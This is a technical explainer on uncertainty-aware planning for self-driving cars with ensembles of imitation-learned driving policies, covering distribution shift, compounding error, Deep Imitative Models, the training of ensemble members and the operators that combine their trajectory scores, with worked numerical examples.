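# Uncertainty-aware planning with ensembles of learned driving policies

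## Why learned driving policies fail on unfamiliar roads

An ensemble of learned driving policies is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same record of good driving. Each network scores the paths a vehicle might take over the next few seconds, and a planner combines the scores to choose a path. The planner treats disagreement among the networks as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar, in which case the vehicle may brake or hand control to a person. The method is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. Researchers at Oxford and Berkeley developed the ensemble method in 2019 and 2020 because a network that drives well on roads like those in its training data can drive badly on roads of a different shape, and its output may not reveal the failure.

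### Learning to drive from demonstrations

A driving policy maps what the vehicle senses to what it should do next. To learn one from demonstrations, engineers record an expert, either a human driver or a scripted autopilot in a simulator, and store each scene with the trajectory the expert then drove. A trajectory is a timed sequence of future positions, and a plan is a trajectory the vehicle is meant to follow. Supervised learning then adjusts a network until its output resembles the expert's, a method usually called behavioural cloning (BC). With BC, engineers do not have to let a half-trained car experiment in traffic or write a reward function, which is a formula that scores driving. Tigas, Filos and colleagues remark in *Robust Imitative Planning* that writing such a formula can be as hard as the driving problem.

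Driving policies use different inputs. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, used LIDAR, a laser scan of the surroundings. They reduced each scan to a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each with a count of the laser points at ground level and another of those above it, and added the vehicle's last few positions and the state of the traffic light. Other systems use camera images, or camera and LIDAR together. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, trained their models on a rendered overhead map of 128 by 128 pixels, each covering one square metre, with 17 layers that describe the road and the vehicles and pedestrians on it. Such a map requires other software to detect the vehicles and cartographers to survey the street beforehand, so a policy that uses it has an easier job than one that uses raw sensor data.

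The output in all these cases is a trajectory. Rhinehart and colleagues' network produces 40 positions at ten per second, or four seconds of driving. A route planner, much like a satellite navigation system, supplies the network with waypoints towards the destination. The network uses these and everything else in view to determine where in the road the car should be over the next few seconds. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a simple feedback loop, then turns the gap between the planned and the actual position into steering, throttle and braking.

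### Distribution shift

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tested learned driving policies on unfamiliar roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policies learned from demonstrations in one simulated town, Town01, which has only right-angled junctions. They then had to drive through roundabouts, hills and turns at odd angles, none of which the demonstrations contained. At a roundabout, the laser grid shows a road that bends around an island, which no training example resembled. The network still computes an output with the weights it learned from crossroads and other familiar roads, but no demonstration determined what that output should be at a roundabout.

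Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. Not every new place differs in ways that matter. Filos and colleagues point out that two earlier methods completed almost every route in CARLA's second town after training in the first, but succeeded in at most 20 per cent of roundabout runs. A good score in a new town is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle a new road shape. One cause of failure is that networks which work from raw perception can learn spurious correlations. For example, a network might associate turning with some detail of the kerb that appears at every turn in the training town, and nothing in the training data would penalise it for doing so.

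Outside the simulator, distribution shift occurs most often when a company expands to new locations. Malinin and colleagues observe that most self-driving companies concentrate their fleets on a few locations and routes because adding a location is expensive, so a fleet faces shift whenever it moves to a new one. Their dataset imitates such a move by taking training scenes from Moscow in dry weather and shifted test scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including scenes with rain and snow. They also warn against dividing scenes sharply into familiar and unfamiliar, because a model may handle some shifts well and still fail on a rare scene from the city where it was trained.

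### How small errors compound

A policy in control of a car also causes distribution shift, because its mistakes change its later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and acts for T steps. If its mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. But a mistake takes the car to a position the expert never occupied, which the training data do not cover, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. The first mistake can occur at any of T steps and lead to up to T wrong steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), εT is 0.1 and εT²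 is 10.

Ross and colleagues note that errors do grow this fast in some problems. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learned policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. The extra error then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake within a few steps. DAgger requires an expert to be available while an imperfect policy has some or all of the control, which is acceptable in the racing game they used as one of their tests but less acceptable on a public road.

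Their count of mistakes suits choices such as left or right better than it suits steering angles, which no network reproduces exactly. Errors can be worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away. The result covers smooth policies that either are deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere, whatever algorithm produced them. It does not rule out better results from policies with richer randomness, policies that commit to several actions at a time, or demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual course.

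In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for two of these exceptions. In a stable system, a policy avoids the exponential growth in error if it predicts a sequence of actions and carries them all out before taking in a new observation. In a system without that stability, adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations helps, because the data then show how the expert gets back on course. Both papers study control systems in general, and neither tests driving. It is also doubtful that these results carry over to ensembles of driving policies, because the founding work by Filos and colleagues used neither safeguard. Their procedure computes a new plan at every step and executes only its beginning, and their simulated expert drove without added noise.

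Compounding error also determines what a test can reveal. In an open-loop test, researchers give the model a recorded scene and measure how far its trajectory lies from the one the recorded vehicle drove. The next scene comes from the recording whatever the model proposed, so its errors never feed back. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, nearly always in a simulator, and its errors change what it sees next; researchers count crashes, other infractions and completed routes. Open-loop tests have the advantage of real traffic in large quantities, but a model can do well on them and still drift off the road when it has to live with its own mistakes. (Zhang and colleagues use "open loop" in the control engineer's sense, for actions carried out without feedback, which has nothing to do with recorded data.)

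### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, is uncertainty in the outcome itself. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a car that waits at a T-junction without indicating. It may turn left or right, and more recordings of T-junctions would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right. Their example is a fleet that enters a new city, where knowledge from old cities may not be sufficient. More data would help here, because recordings from the new city would rule out models that fit the old streets but predict poorly on the new ones.

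The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the policy's inputs. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a blog post by the Oxford research group OATML about its paper of the same name, explains this. Whether the car should turn left or right at a junction is uncertain only until the policy is given the destination. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore the uncertainty that more training examples of the same kind cannot remove, though an extra input sometimes can.

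Rhinehart and colleagues built their model to represent aleatoric uncertainty. It assigns a probability density to every trajectory, so at a junction it can give high density to both a left turn and a right turn. The density need not fall in an unfamiliar scene, because it is conditional on the scene and always totals one over all possible trajectories. It ranks trajectories against each other but does not measure how familiar the scene is. Training makes the ranking sensible where there are demonstrations. Elsewhere, according to Tigas and colleagues, the model's output is undetermined. In their example, a rubbish bin stands in the street, a sight missing from the training data, and the model's estimate fails, so unsafe trajectories look acceptable. Filos and colleagues checked a single model's likelihood four seconds before each of 50 crashes and found it useless as a warning.

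### Several networks in place of one

An ensemble can reveal epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train several networks on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting weights and, in the procedure of Filos and colleagues, each on a different random resample of the data. Where demonstrations are plentiful, all the networks have learned to fit them, so their scores are similar. At the roundabout, the demonstrations don't constrain the networks, which may extrapolate differently because they started from different weights. Their disagreement can then provide the missing warning. According to Malinin and colleagues, combining the networks' scores also helps the planner because the networks tend to learn different spurious correlations, which partly cancel.

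Even so, the members of an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree when they are wrong. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well fail in the same situations and agree on a bad trajectory, leaving the ensemble as confidently wrong as any single member. How often this happens can only be determined empirically.

### From imitative models to diffusion planners

The same people wrote much of the work on this method. In 2018, Rhinehart and colleagues introduced the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), a network that estimates the probability density of expert trajectories and that a planner can steer towards a goal. Tigas and colleagues combined several such models in a 2019 workshop paper, called the method robust imitative planning (RIP), and measured how often its plans left the road in simulated scenes. Filos and colleagues published the full paper at ICML in 2020, with closed-loop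 tests on unfamiliar roads and a variant that requests expert help when the networks disagree. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues, most of them at the Russian company Yandex, applied the method to predicting where other vehicles will go. They used RIP as the baseline on their dataset of 600,000 recorded scenes, and its uncertainty scores distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones hardly better than chance.

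*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes several newer planners. TransFuser++ combines camera and LIDAR features in a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and predicts a path and a target speed. VADv2 assigns a probability to each of 4,096 predefined trajectories. DiffusionDrive, GoalFlow and Diffusion Planner use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from expert trajectories and can then turn pure noise into a plausible new trajectory in a few steps. The paper's own system, EnDfuser, combines a diffusion planner with the perception part of TransFuser++. It generates 128 candidate trajectories for each frame of sensor data, running at about 29 frames a second on one graphics card.

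The "ensemble" in their title is this set of 128 samples, all from one trained network. Their spread shows how many courses of action are plausible according to that network, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to disagreement between separately trained models. RIP also could not use such a planner as one of its members without modification. Tigas and colleagues call an exact density for any trajectory critical to their approach, and a diffusion planner of this kind generates trajectories without computing their densities. A fixed list of trajectories with a probability for each, as in VADv2, would in principle be easier to combine across networks.

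## The member models and how an ensemble of them is trained

Each member of the ensemble must be able to score any trajectory, including one generated by another member. The score is a log-density, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the trajectory in the current scene. For a given scene, a higher score means that the trajectory is closer to what an expert would be expected to do, judging by the demonstrations.

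### Scoring a trajectory step by step

A trajectory y is a list of positions s₁, s₂, …, s_T, and x is everything the model receives about the scene. With 40 positions of two coordinates each, the density of y is a function of 80 numbers. The chain rule of probability makes this function manageable by writing it exactly as the product of the density of the first position, the density of the second given the first, the density of the third given the first two, and so on.

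The approximation comes next. Filos and colleagues take each factor to be a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve:

q(y | x) = ∏ N(sₜ ; μₜ, Σₜ), with the product over t = 1, …, T

Here μₜ is the mean, the most probable position at step t. The covariance Σₜ describes how far the position may plausibly lie from the mean in each direction. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, computes μₜ and Σₜ from the scene and all the positions before step t.

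Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With one dimension and a standard deviation σₜ, each step adds

log N(sₜ ; μₜ, σₜ²) = −½ log 2π − log σₜ − (sₜ − μₜ)² / 2σₜ²

Suppose a car moves along a straight road at 36 km/h, which is 1 m per tenth of a second, and its last two recorded positions are −1 m and 0 m. For each step, the network's mean is the point the car would reach if it kept its latest speed, and the standard deviation is 0.2 m. The first mean is then 1.0 m. Trajectory A goes to 1.2 m and then to 2.2 m. Its first position is one standard deviation from the mean and adds −0.92 + 1.61 − 0.50 = 0.19 to the log-likelihood. The car has just covered 1.2 m and would cover another 1.2 m at the same speed, so the second mean is 2.4 m. The second position, 2.2 m, is also one standard deviation from its mean and adds another 0.19. Trajectory B also ends at 2.2 m but passes through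 1.1 m.

| Trajectory | Mean, step 1 | Position | Log-density | Mean, step 2 | Position | Log-density | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 0.19 | 2.4 m | 2.2 m | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.0 m | 1.1 m | 0.57 | 2.2 m | 2.2 m | 0.69 | 1.26 |

A and B both end at 2.2 m, but B's density is about 2.4 times A's because A speeds up and then slows down within a fifth of a second. The score therefore depends on how the car reaches its final position as well as on the position itself.

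All the log-densities in the table are positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one when it is concentrated in a small space. Its value also depends on the unit of length. In centimetres, every entry for a single step would be lower by log 100, or 4.6, so only differences between scores in the same unit are informative. In one set of simulated drives by Rhinehart and colleagues, the chosen plans had a mean log-density of about 104, or 1.3 for each of the 80 coordinates. A Gaussian has a log-density of 1.3 at its peak when its standard deviation is about 11 cm (if the positions are in metres). The model's distribution for the next tenth of a second was thus very narrow.

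### Training by maximum likelihood

Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the average log-density of the demonstrated trajectories, which is maximum-likelihood estimation. The training data contain no examples of bad driving. Bad trajectories receive low density only because the density integrates to one, so raising it on the expert trajectories lowers it on others.

The formula for a single step shows how the network learns a suitable spread. Suppose experts' positions scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the network's σ is also 0.5 m, the average log-density is −0.73. If σ is 2 m, the average falls to −1.64 because the density is spread too thinly. If σ is 0.1 m, the average drops to −11.1 because the squared error is divided by a very small number. Training therefore penalises a spread that is too narrow far more than one that is too wide, and pushes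 σ towards the real scatter, which is the aleatoric uncertainty of the demonstrations. On a road unlike any in the demonstrations, the network extrapolates both σ and the mean, and training has not fitted σ to the size of the errors there.

### How a chain of single peaks can represent left or right

A single Gaussian has one peak. If a model used one to predict a car's position four seconds after it reached a T-junction, and half the experts had turned left and half right, the best-fitting mean would be straight ahead, between the two roads, where no expert drove.

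The step-by-step model avoids this because each mean depends on the positions already chosen. Suppose the first position, measured across the road, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. About half of the draws fall to the left. For those draws the network can place the next mean a little further left, and the one after that further still, until the car is on the left-hand road. Draws that start to the right end up on the right-hand road. Over many draws, the distribution of positions after four seconds has two peaks, although each step's distribution, given the earlier positions, has only one.

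Filos and colleagues rely on this mechanism. They mention more flexible alternatives, such as a mixture of several Gaussians, but found a single Gaussian sufficient. The mechanism works best when the steps are short. After a tenth of a second, a left turn and a right turn differ by centimetres, which one Gaussian can cover. If the model predicted only one position per second, the two turns could be metres apart at the first step, and one Gaussian would have to cover both positions and the gap between them.

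Even with short steps, a Gaussian may misrepresent rare behaviour in its tails. Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) addressed this in models that predict human drivers' actions for use in simulators. They used quantile regression, which learns thresholds such as the value that 95 per cent of actions stay below, and a kind of flow built from such thresholds. They trained both by behavioural cloning on recordings from several highways. Neither method requires a Gaussian's strong assumption about the shape of the distribution.

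### The behavioural cloning member

The 2020 study by Filos and colleagues built its ensembles from Deep Imitative Models. In 2021 Malinin and colleagues compared these with a simpler type of member they call behavioural cloning (BC). The name is slightly misleading, since both types are trained on demonstrations by supervised learning. Their BC model uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. The model outputs the mean and covariance of the next position at every step.

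To train the network to predict step ten, engineers must give it positions for steps one to nine. They can take these from the recording, which is called teacher forcing, or let the network sample its own. Malinin and colleagues found that BC did significantly better on every dataset and measure when it sampled its own positions during training. This is probably because the network must continue from its own samples when it predicts, while teacher forcing prepares it only for positions that a real driver reached. The same gap between training and use makes small errors compound when a policy drives.

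In principle, training on samples weakens the mechanism behind "left or right". Suppose the recorded driver turned left while the network's sampled positions have drifted to the right. The target for the next step still lies on the left. Given the scene, the sampled positions carry no information about which way the recorded driver went. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would therefore stop using them and place each mean at the average of all the recorded drivers' positions. Real training falls well short of that minimum, but the results of Malinin and colleagues are consistent with this tendency: BC had a lower weighted average error, while DIM more often had one accurate trajectory among its five best. Malinin and colleagues tentatively suggest that DIM's predictions are more varied.

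### The Deep Imitative Model as a flow

DIM generates a trajectory from random noise. At each step it draws zₜ, a pair of numbers from a standard Gaussian, and computes

sₜ = μₜ + σₜ zₜ, where μₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂ + mₜ

The first two terms of the mean equal the last position plus the last displacement, which is where the car would be if it kept its velocity. The worked example above used this rule. The network supplies only the correction mₜ, for braking or steering, and σₜ, a two-by-two matrix that scales and tilts the noise. This constant-velocity bias is a sensible starting point for the network because driving straight at a constant speed requires no correction.

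The correction depends on the road at the car's predicted position. Rhinehart and colleagues first run the LIDAR grid through convolutional layers, which turn the raw counts in each cell and its surroundings into eight features. At each step, the network looks up the features at the car's predicted position. It combines them with its memory, a summary of the car's past movement and the traffic light's state, and outputs mₜ and σₜ. The network computes σₜ with a matrix exponential as the last step, which guarantees that σₜ has an inverse.

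Because every σₜ has an inverse, the calculation can run backwards: for any trajectory there is exactly one noise sequence that produces it. A model of this kind is a normalising flow, and it is autoregressive because each step depends on the earlier ones. The density of a trajectory is the density of its noise, divided by the factor by which the flow stretches space around it. This is the change-of-variables formula:

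log q(y | x) = Σ [ log N(zₜ ; 0, I) − log |det σₜ| ], where zₜ = σₜ⁻¹(sₜ − μₜ)

The sum runs over all steps. The stretching factor is the determinant of an 80-by-80 matrix. This determinant reduces to a product of 40 small ones because each position depends only on current and earlier noise.

For example, in the first step of trajectory A, the position of 1.2 m corresponds to z = 1, whose log-density is −1.42. Subtracting log 0.2, which is −1.61, gives 0.19, the same value as before. The two calculations always agree because shifting and scaling Gaussian noise gives a Gaussian with mean μₜ and covariance σₜσₜᵀ.

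DIM and BC therefore use the same family of distributions. Malinin and colleagues write a single likelihood formula for both, and Rhinehart and colleagues also write each step of the flow as a Gaussian in their appendix. DIM's flow uses a single shift and scale, so it is no more flexible than a chain of Gaussians. Flows have a reputation for greater flexibility, and Filos and colleagues list them among the more expressive alternatives to their own Gaussian steps, but this applies only to flows that stack several transformations or use non-linear ones.

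The papers support two other differences between DIM and BC. Rhinehart and colleagues built the constant-velocity rule into DIM, whereas the description of BC mentions no such rule. DIM also trains on recorded earlier positions, a form of teacher forcing, while BC trained on positions it had sampled itself. DIM needs the recorded positions because its density depends on the noise behind the recorded trajectory, which the model can recover only from those positions. Differences between BC and DIM in tests are more likely to come from the training procedure or the network's design than from the form of the likelihood.

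### Planning towards a goal

DIM learns from demonstrations without any record of where the expert was heading. Rhinehart and colleagues add the destination later, through Bayes' rule:

log p(y | goal, x) = log q(y | x) + log p(goal | y, x) − log p(goal | x)

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so a planner can drop it and maximise the sum of the other two, the imitation score and the goal likelihood. The goal likelihood measures how well the trajectory leads to the destination. Engineers write it by hand and can change it without retraining the network.

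The simplest version is a Gaussian around a goal point. If the plan ends at distance d from the goal and the tolerance is ε, the log-density is −d²/(2ε²) plus a constant. Missing the goal by 2 m lowers the log-density by 2 at a tolerance of 1 m, but by only 0.125 at a tolerance of 4 m. With several waypoints, an average of Gaussians around them is high for a plan that ends near any one of them. Rhinehart and colleagues used the next 20 waypoints of the route, spaced 2 m apart, so the car could stop early behind an obstacle or travel further on a clear road.

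A second version uses a goal region, such as a polygon drawn around the lane ahead. The likelihood is one if the plan ends inside the region and zero if it ends outside. This jump gives a gradient-based search no slope to follow, so Rhinehart and colleagues solve for the last position exactly. The last position has a Gaussian distribution given the earlier ones. The best end point is the mean of that distribution if it lies inside the polygon, and otherwise the point on the polygon's edge with the highest density. The search then only has to adjust the earlier positions.

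Engineers can also assign a penalty to places the car should avoid, such as potholes that appear on a map after training. The planner subtracts the penalty at each position on the trajectory from the total score. The penalty and goal terms are added together because each enters the score as a logarithm.

To find a good plan, the planner starts from random noise and computes the corresponding trajectory and its score. It then changes the noise in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this until the score stops rising. The PID controller follows the resulting plan for a few steps before the planner computes a new one. Rhinehart and colleagues expected searching over noise to be numerically easier than searching over positions, but did not formally compare the two.

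The balance between imitation and destination depends on the tolerance. Rhinehart and colleagues report a mean imitation score of about 104 against a mean goal term of −4, and conclude that imitation mostly dominates the value of the final plans. But the imitation score would change with the unit of length, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The choice of plan depends on how much each term varies between candidates. When Rhinehart and colleagues deliberately placed the waypoints on the wrong side of the road, they had to widen the tolerance before the imitation score outweighed the goals.

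Robust imitative planning keeps the same objective and Gaussian goal term but replaces the single imitation score with a combination of the members' scores, such as their minimum or mean. A later paper, *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning* (2022), instead obtains its goals by training a normalising flow to predict a distribution over them from camera or other sensor data. It then fits candidate trajectories to the shape of the road and the vehicle's dynamics. The paper reports the best results to that date on CARNOVEL, the set of unfamiliar simulated roads that Filos and colleagues published.

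### What a single model achieved in CARLA

Rhinehart and colleagues trained DIM on about 25 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot in Town01, among 100 other vehicles. In each test, the car had to drive without a collision to the point on the road network furthest from its start. With Gaussian goals and traffic, DIM succeeded in 92 per cent of runs in Town01 and 100 per cent in Town02, which it had not seen in training. The best earlier method in their comparison, a cloning network that used camera images, succeeded in 66 per cent of runs in Town02.

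The earlier methods' figures came from another team's tests, often on shorter routes. DIM used LIDAR, and the simulator supplied its exact past positions and the state of the traffic lights. Rhinehart and colleagues also built two methods with the same inputs, which allow a fairer comparison. In Town02, a cloning network that predicted a target for the controller succeeded in 36 per cent of runs, and a planner with a learned model of the car's motion and hand-written obstacle costs succeeded in 48 per cent. DIM did much better than both. Differences among DIM's own variants are weaker evidence because each variant may have had few runs. All their success rates in traffic are multiples of 4 per cent, which would fit 25 runs each, and in that case 92 and 100 per cent are two failures apart.

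The car completed every run in Town02 but drove through 12 per cent of red lights. Rhinehart and colleagues then removed all waypoints more than 5 m ahead whenever the light was red. Violations in Town02 fell to zero, and the success rate was 92 per cent.

They also tested the planner with poor goals and new hazards, in ten runs per town. When they displaced half of the waypoints at random, with a standard deviation of 8 m, the car still completed 70 per cent of runs in Town01 and 50 per cent in Town02. With simulated potholes on the cost map, the car hit 10 of 230 in Town01, compared with 177 without the map. In Town02, the hits fell from 82 to 35 of 154. Avoiding the potholes reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to 90 per cent in Town01 and 70 per cent in Town02, and the car spent more time in the wrong lane.

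Rhinehart and colleagues also tested whether the planner's score could warn of unreliable plans. On 1,650 scenes held back from training, they planned towards places where the expert had gone and towards points 2.5 m off the road. They counted a plan as unreliable if its score fell more than one standard deviation below the usual mean. This rule caught 97.5 per cent of the off-road plans and wrongly flagged 10.6 per cent of the good ones. The scenes resembled the training data and only the goals were bad, so this result does not contradict the finding that a single model's likelihood failed to warn of crashes on unfamiliar roads.

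### Making the members differ

Many settings of a network's weights fit a finite set of demonstrations about equally well. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights given the data. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a neural network of useful size, so Filos and colleagues roughly approximate it with K separately trained networks, each representing one plausible explanation of the demonstrations.

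Each member starts from random weights and learns from its own bootstrap sample, a random selection of demonstrations that can include the same one more than once. Even when the sample is as large as the original dataset, it leaves out about 37 per cent of the demonstrations.

Malinin and colleagues instead trained each member with a different random seed, as in the standard deep ensembles method. The seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so every member can learn from all the data. In both procedures the members differ by chance, and neither procedure trains them to disagree on unfamiliar scenes.

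As an alternative to separate networks, Filos and colleagues tried Monte Carlo dropout, which produces varied outputs from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training pass, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally all units stay on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units at test time. Each pass therefore produces a slightly different output, as if it came from another ensemble member.

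Malinin and colleagues also tested a dropout ensemble, in which several networks trained from different seeds each use dropout at test time. According to earlier research they draw on, separate training runs tend to arrive at distinct solutions, while dropout explores variations around one solution. They therefore expected a dropout ensemble to cover both.

| Method | Source of variation | Networks to train | Tested by |
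|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Random seed | K | Malinin and colleagues |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Starting weights and resampled data | K | Filos and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off in each pass | 1 | Filos and colleagues |
| Dropout ensemble | Random seed and units switched off | K | Malinin and colleagues |

The accuracy results of Malinin and colleagues modestly favour separately trained networks. On recorded scenes from new cities, the average error of a single BC network, weighted by its confidence in each trajectory, was 1.41 m. Averaging the scores of three networks reduced the error to 1.32 m, and averaging those of five reduced it to 1.30 m, so most of the gain came from the first two additional networks. Adding dropout did not change the error of either one network or five. It did slightly reduce the error of the best of five trajectories, from 1.08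 m to 1.04 m for a single network. These figures measure only accuracy, and an ensemble could improve its predictions without its disagreement becoming a better warning.

### The cost of several networks

Training K members takes K times the computation of training one. The runs are independent, so K machines can train the whole ensemble in the time one member takes. Storage also grows K-fold, but this hardly matters for a network as small as the original DIM. Its published layer sizes add up to roughly 100,000 weights, so five copies would take up about two megabytes.

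Computation in the moving car is a tighter constraint. Most of DIM's computation is in the convolutional layers, which need about 2.7 billion multiplications for each LIDAR grid, based on the same layer sizes. Each member repeats this for every new scan. Scoring a candidate then uses only the small recurrent part of the network, but the number of scores can grow with the square of K. In Malinin and colleagues' set-up, each member proposes ten trajectories and every member scores all the proposals, so a single network computes 10 scores per request and an ensemble of five computes 250.

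The planner of Filos and colleagues improves its trajectory by gradient search, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through every member. They give no limit for K, the number of members. The usage example in OATomobile, the research software that accompanies their paper, loads four trained models into one planning agent.

The K-fold increase in computation is a bigger problem for larger planners. A single copy of the diffusion planner EnDfuser runs at 29 frames a second, so five separately trained copies taking turns on one graphics card would run at about six. Malinin and colleagues name computation and memory as the main drawbacks of ensembles in general.

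### Members without an explicit density

Rhinehart and colleagues require a member model to compute a density for any trajectory. If the planner is gradient-based, it also needs the slope of that density, which gives the direction in which to change the trajectory. They add that other models with these properties could replace theirs.

Planners that score a fixed list of trajectories, such as VADv2, meet the first requirement in a restricted form. Engineers can train several such networks from different seeds on the same list and compare their probabilities entry by entry. Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02 to the same left turn. The logarithms are −1.2, −1.3 and −3.9, and their variance measures disagreement just as it does for log-densities. The planner needs no gradient because it can check every trajectory on the list.

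A fixed list may contain no good match for a road that requires a new manoeuvre. Filos and colleagues tested a small list by grouping the expert trajectories from the training town into 64 typical shapes and letting the ensemble choose among them. Planning became 20 times faster, with no loss of performance in familiar scenes, but the list was not useful on unfamiliar roads, and they went back to gradient search. VADv2's list of 4,096 covers far more shapes, but it also comes from past driving, so the same problem may arise.

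Diffusion planners have the opposite problem. They can generate a trajectory of any shape, but do not give its density directly. In the closely related method of flow matching, the network learns a velocity that gradually carries random noise to a finished trajectory. In sbi's general-purpose *FlowMatchingEstimator*, for example, the network returns this velocity and a numerical solver follows it. In principle, the solver can also compute a density by running backwards from the trajectory to its noise and adding up how much the flow stretches or compresses space along the way, which is a continuous version of the determinant term in DIM. Many diffusion models allow a similar calculation.

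Measuring the stretching exactly for a trajectory of 80 numbers takes about 80 derivative calculations at every solver step. Random estimates take less computation but are noisy. This is a particular problem for an ensemble, because disagreement is the variance of the members' log-densities, and estimation error would add to that variance. The recent driving systems generate trajectories in only a few steps, so they follow the underlying flow only roughly, and the calculated density may not match the trajectories they produce.

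With diffusion networks, averaging the members' scores would be easier to imitate than taking the minimum. A diffusion network's output approximates the slope of the log-density at each noise level, and averaging the members' slopes gives the slope of their average log-density. Engineers could therefore average the outputs of several networks while generating one trajectory, although the result is only approximate at the noisier stages. Taking the minimum requires knowing which member gives the lowest density, which engineers cannot determine from the slopes alone. It would be simpler to let each separately trained network generate its own trajectories and measure how far apart the resulting groups are. That distance would show disagreement between models, but Filos and colleagues tested a different quantity, so their results cannot show how well the distance warns of a crash.

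## Choosing a trajectory when the models disagree

An ensemble of K members gives each candidate trajectory K scores. To choose a trajectory, the planner needs an aggregation operator, a rule that reduces each trajectory's K scores to one. On a familiar road, the members' scores are similar, and most operators lead to much the same plan. At a roundabout that the demonstrations did not cover, the scores may differ widely, and the choice of operator can determine whether the car hits the central island.

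### The objective and its four operators

Robust imitative planning (RIP) chooses

y* = arg max over y of [ ⊕ₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(goal | y) ]

Here qₖ(y | x) is the density that member k assigns to trajectory y in scene x, ⊕ₖ is the aggregation operator, and p(goal | y) is the hand-written goal likelihood that a single Deep Imitative Model (DIM) also uses. "Arg max" means the trajectory that maximizes the expression in brackets. Filos and colleagues propose the mean and the minimum as operators and compare them with two baselines, a single member and the maximum.

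| Operator | Formula | Name |
|---|---|---|
| One member | log q₁ | Deep Imitative Model |
| Maximum | maxₖ log qₖ | Best case (RIP-BCM) |
| Mean of logs | (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ | Model average (RIP-MA) |
| Minimum | minₖ log qₖ | Worst case (RIP-WCM) |

The goal term depends on the trajectory but not on the member, so adding it to every member's score raises both the minimum and the mean by exactly that term. With either method, the planner can add the goal term before or after aggregation. The order does matter with a plain sum, which is how Filos and colleagues print the model average (Σₖ log qₖ), although they label it a geometric mean. If the planner adds the goal term once, after summing, the term has only 1/K of its proper weight. For a Gaussian goal, this multiplies the tolerance by √K, so with four members a tolerance of 1 m becomes 2 m. Dividing the sum by K avoids the problem.

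Taking the minimum involves a subtler approximation. A planner with one model can drop the term log p(goal | x) from Bayes' rule because it is the same for every trajectory. In an ensemble, the term differs between members because each has its own estimate of how probable the goal is in this scene. Dropping it doesn't change which trajectory has the highest mean score, but it can change which member gives the lowest score. Filos and colleagues drop it for both the mean and the minimum, so their worst case is the lowest raw imitation score. Dropping the term avoids computing an integral over all possible trajectories.

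### Three members and three trajectories

Suppose three members score trajectories A, B and C, which all reach the goal equally well. The members give A densities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, B a density of 0.3 each, and C densities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The table gives the combined score under each operator, plus two other averages for comparison. It shows the exponential of the mean of logs, which is the geometric mean.

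| Operator | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Member 3 alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | C |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A or C |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.433 | 0.300 | 0.267 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.330 | 0.300 | 0.182 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.138 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | B |

The geometric mean selects A by a small margin, and would select B if member 3's score for A fell from 0.1 to below 0.075. The arithmetic mean would select A even if member 3 scored it zero. A and C tie under the maximum, although two of the three members score C at only 0.1.

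Whether A or B is the better choice depends on why member 3 scores A so low. Its random resample of the demonstrations may have included the few drives past a raised kerb like the one on A's path. If so, the low score is a valid warning, and B is better. But member 3 may fit this type of junction badly, in which case B departs unnecessarily from what experts do. The planner cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

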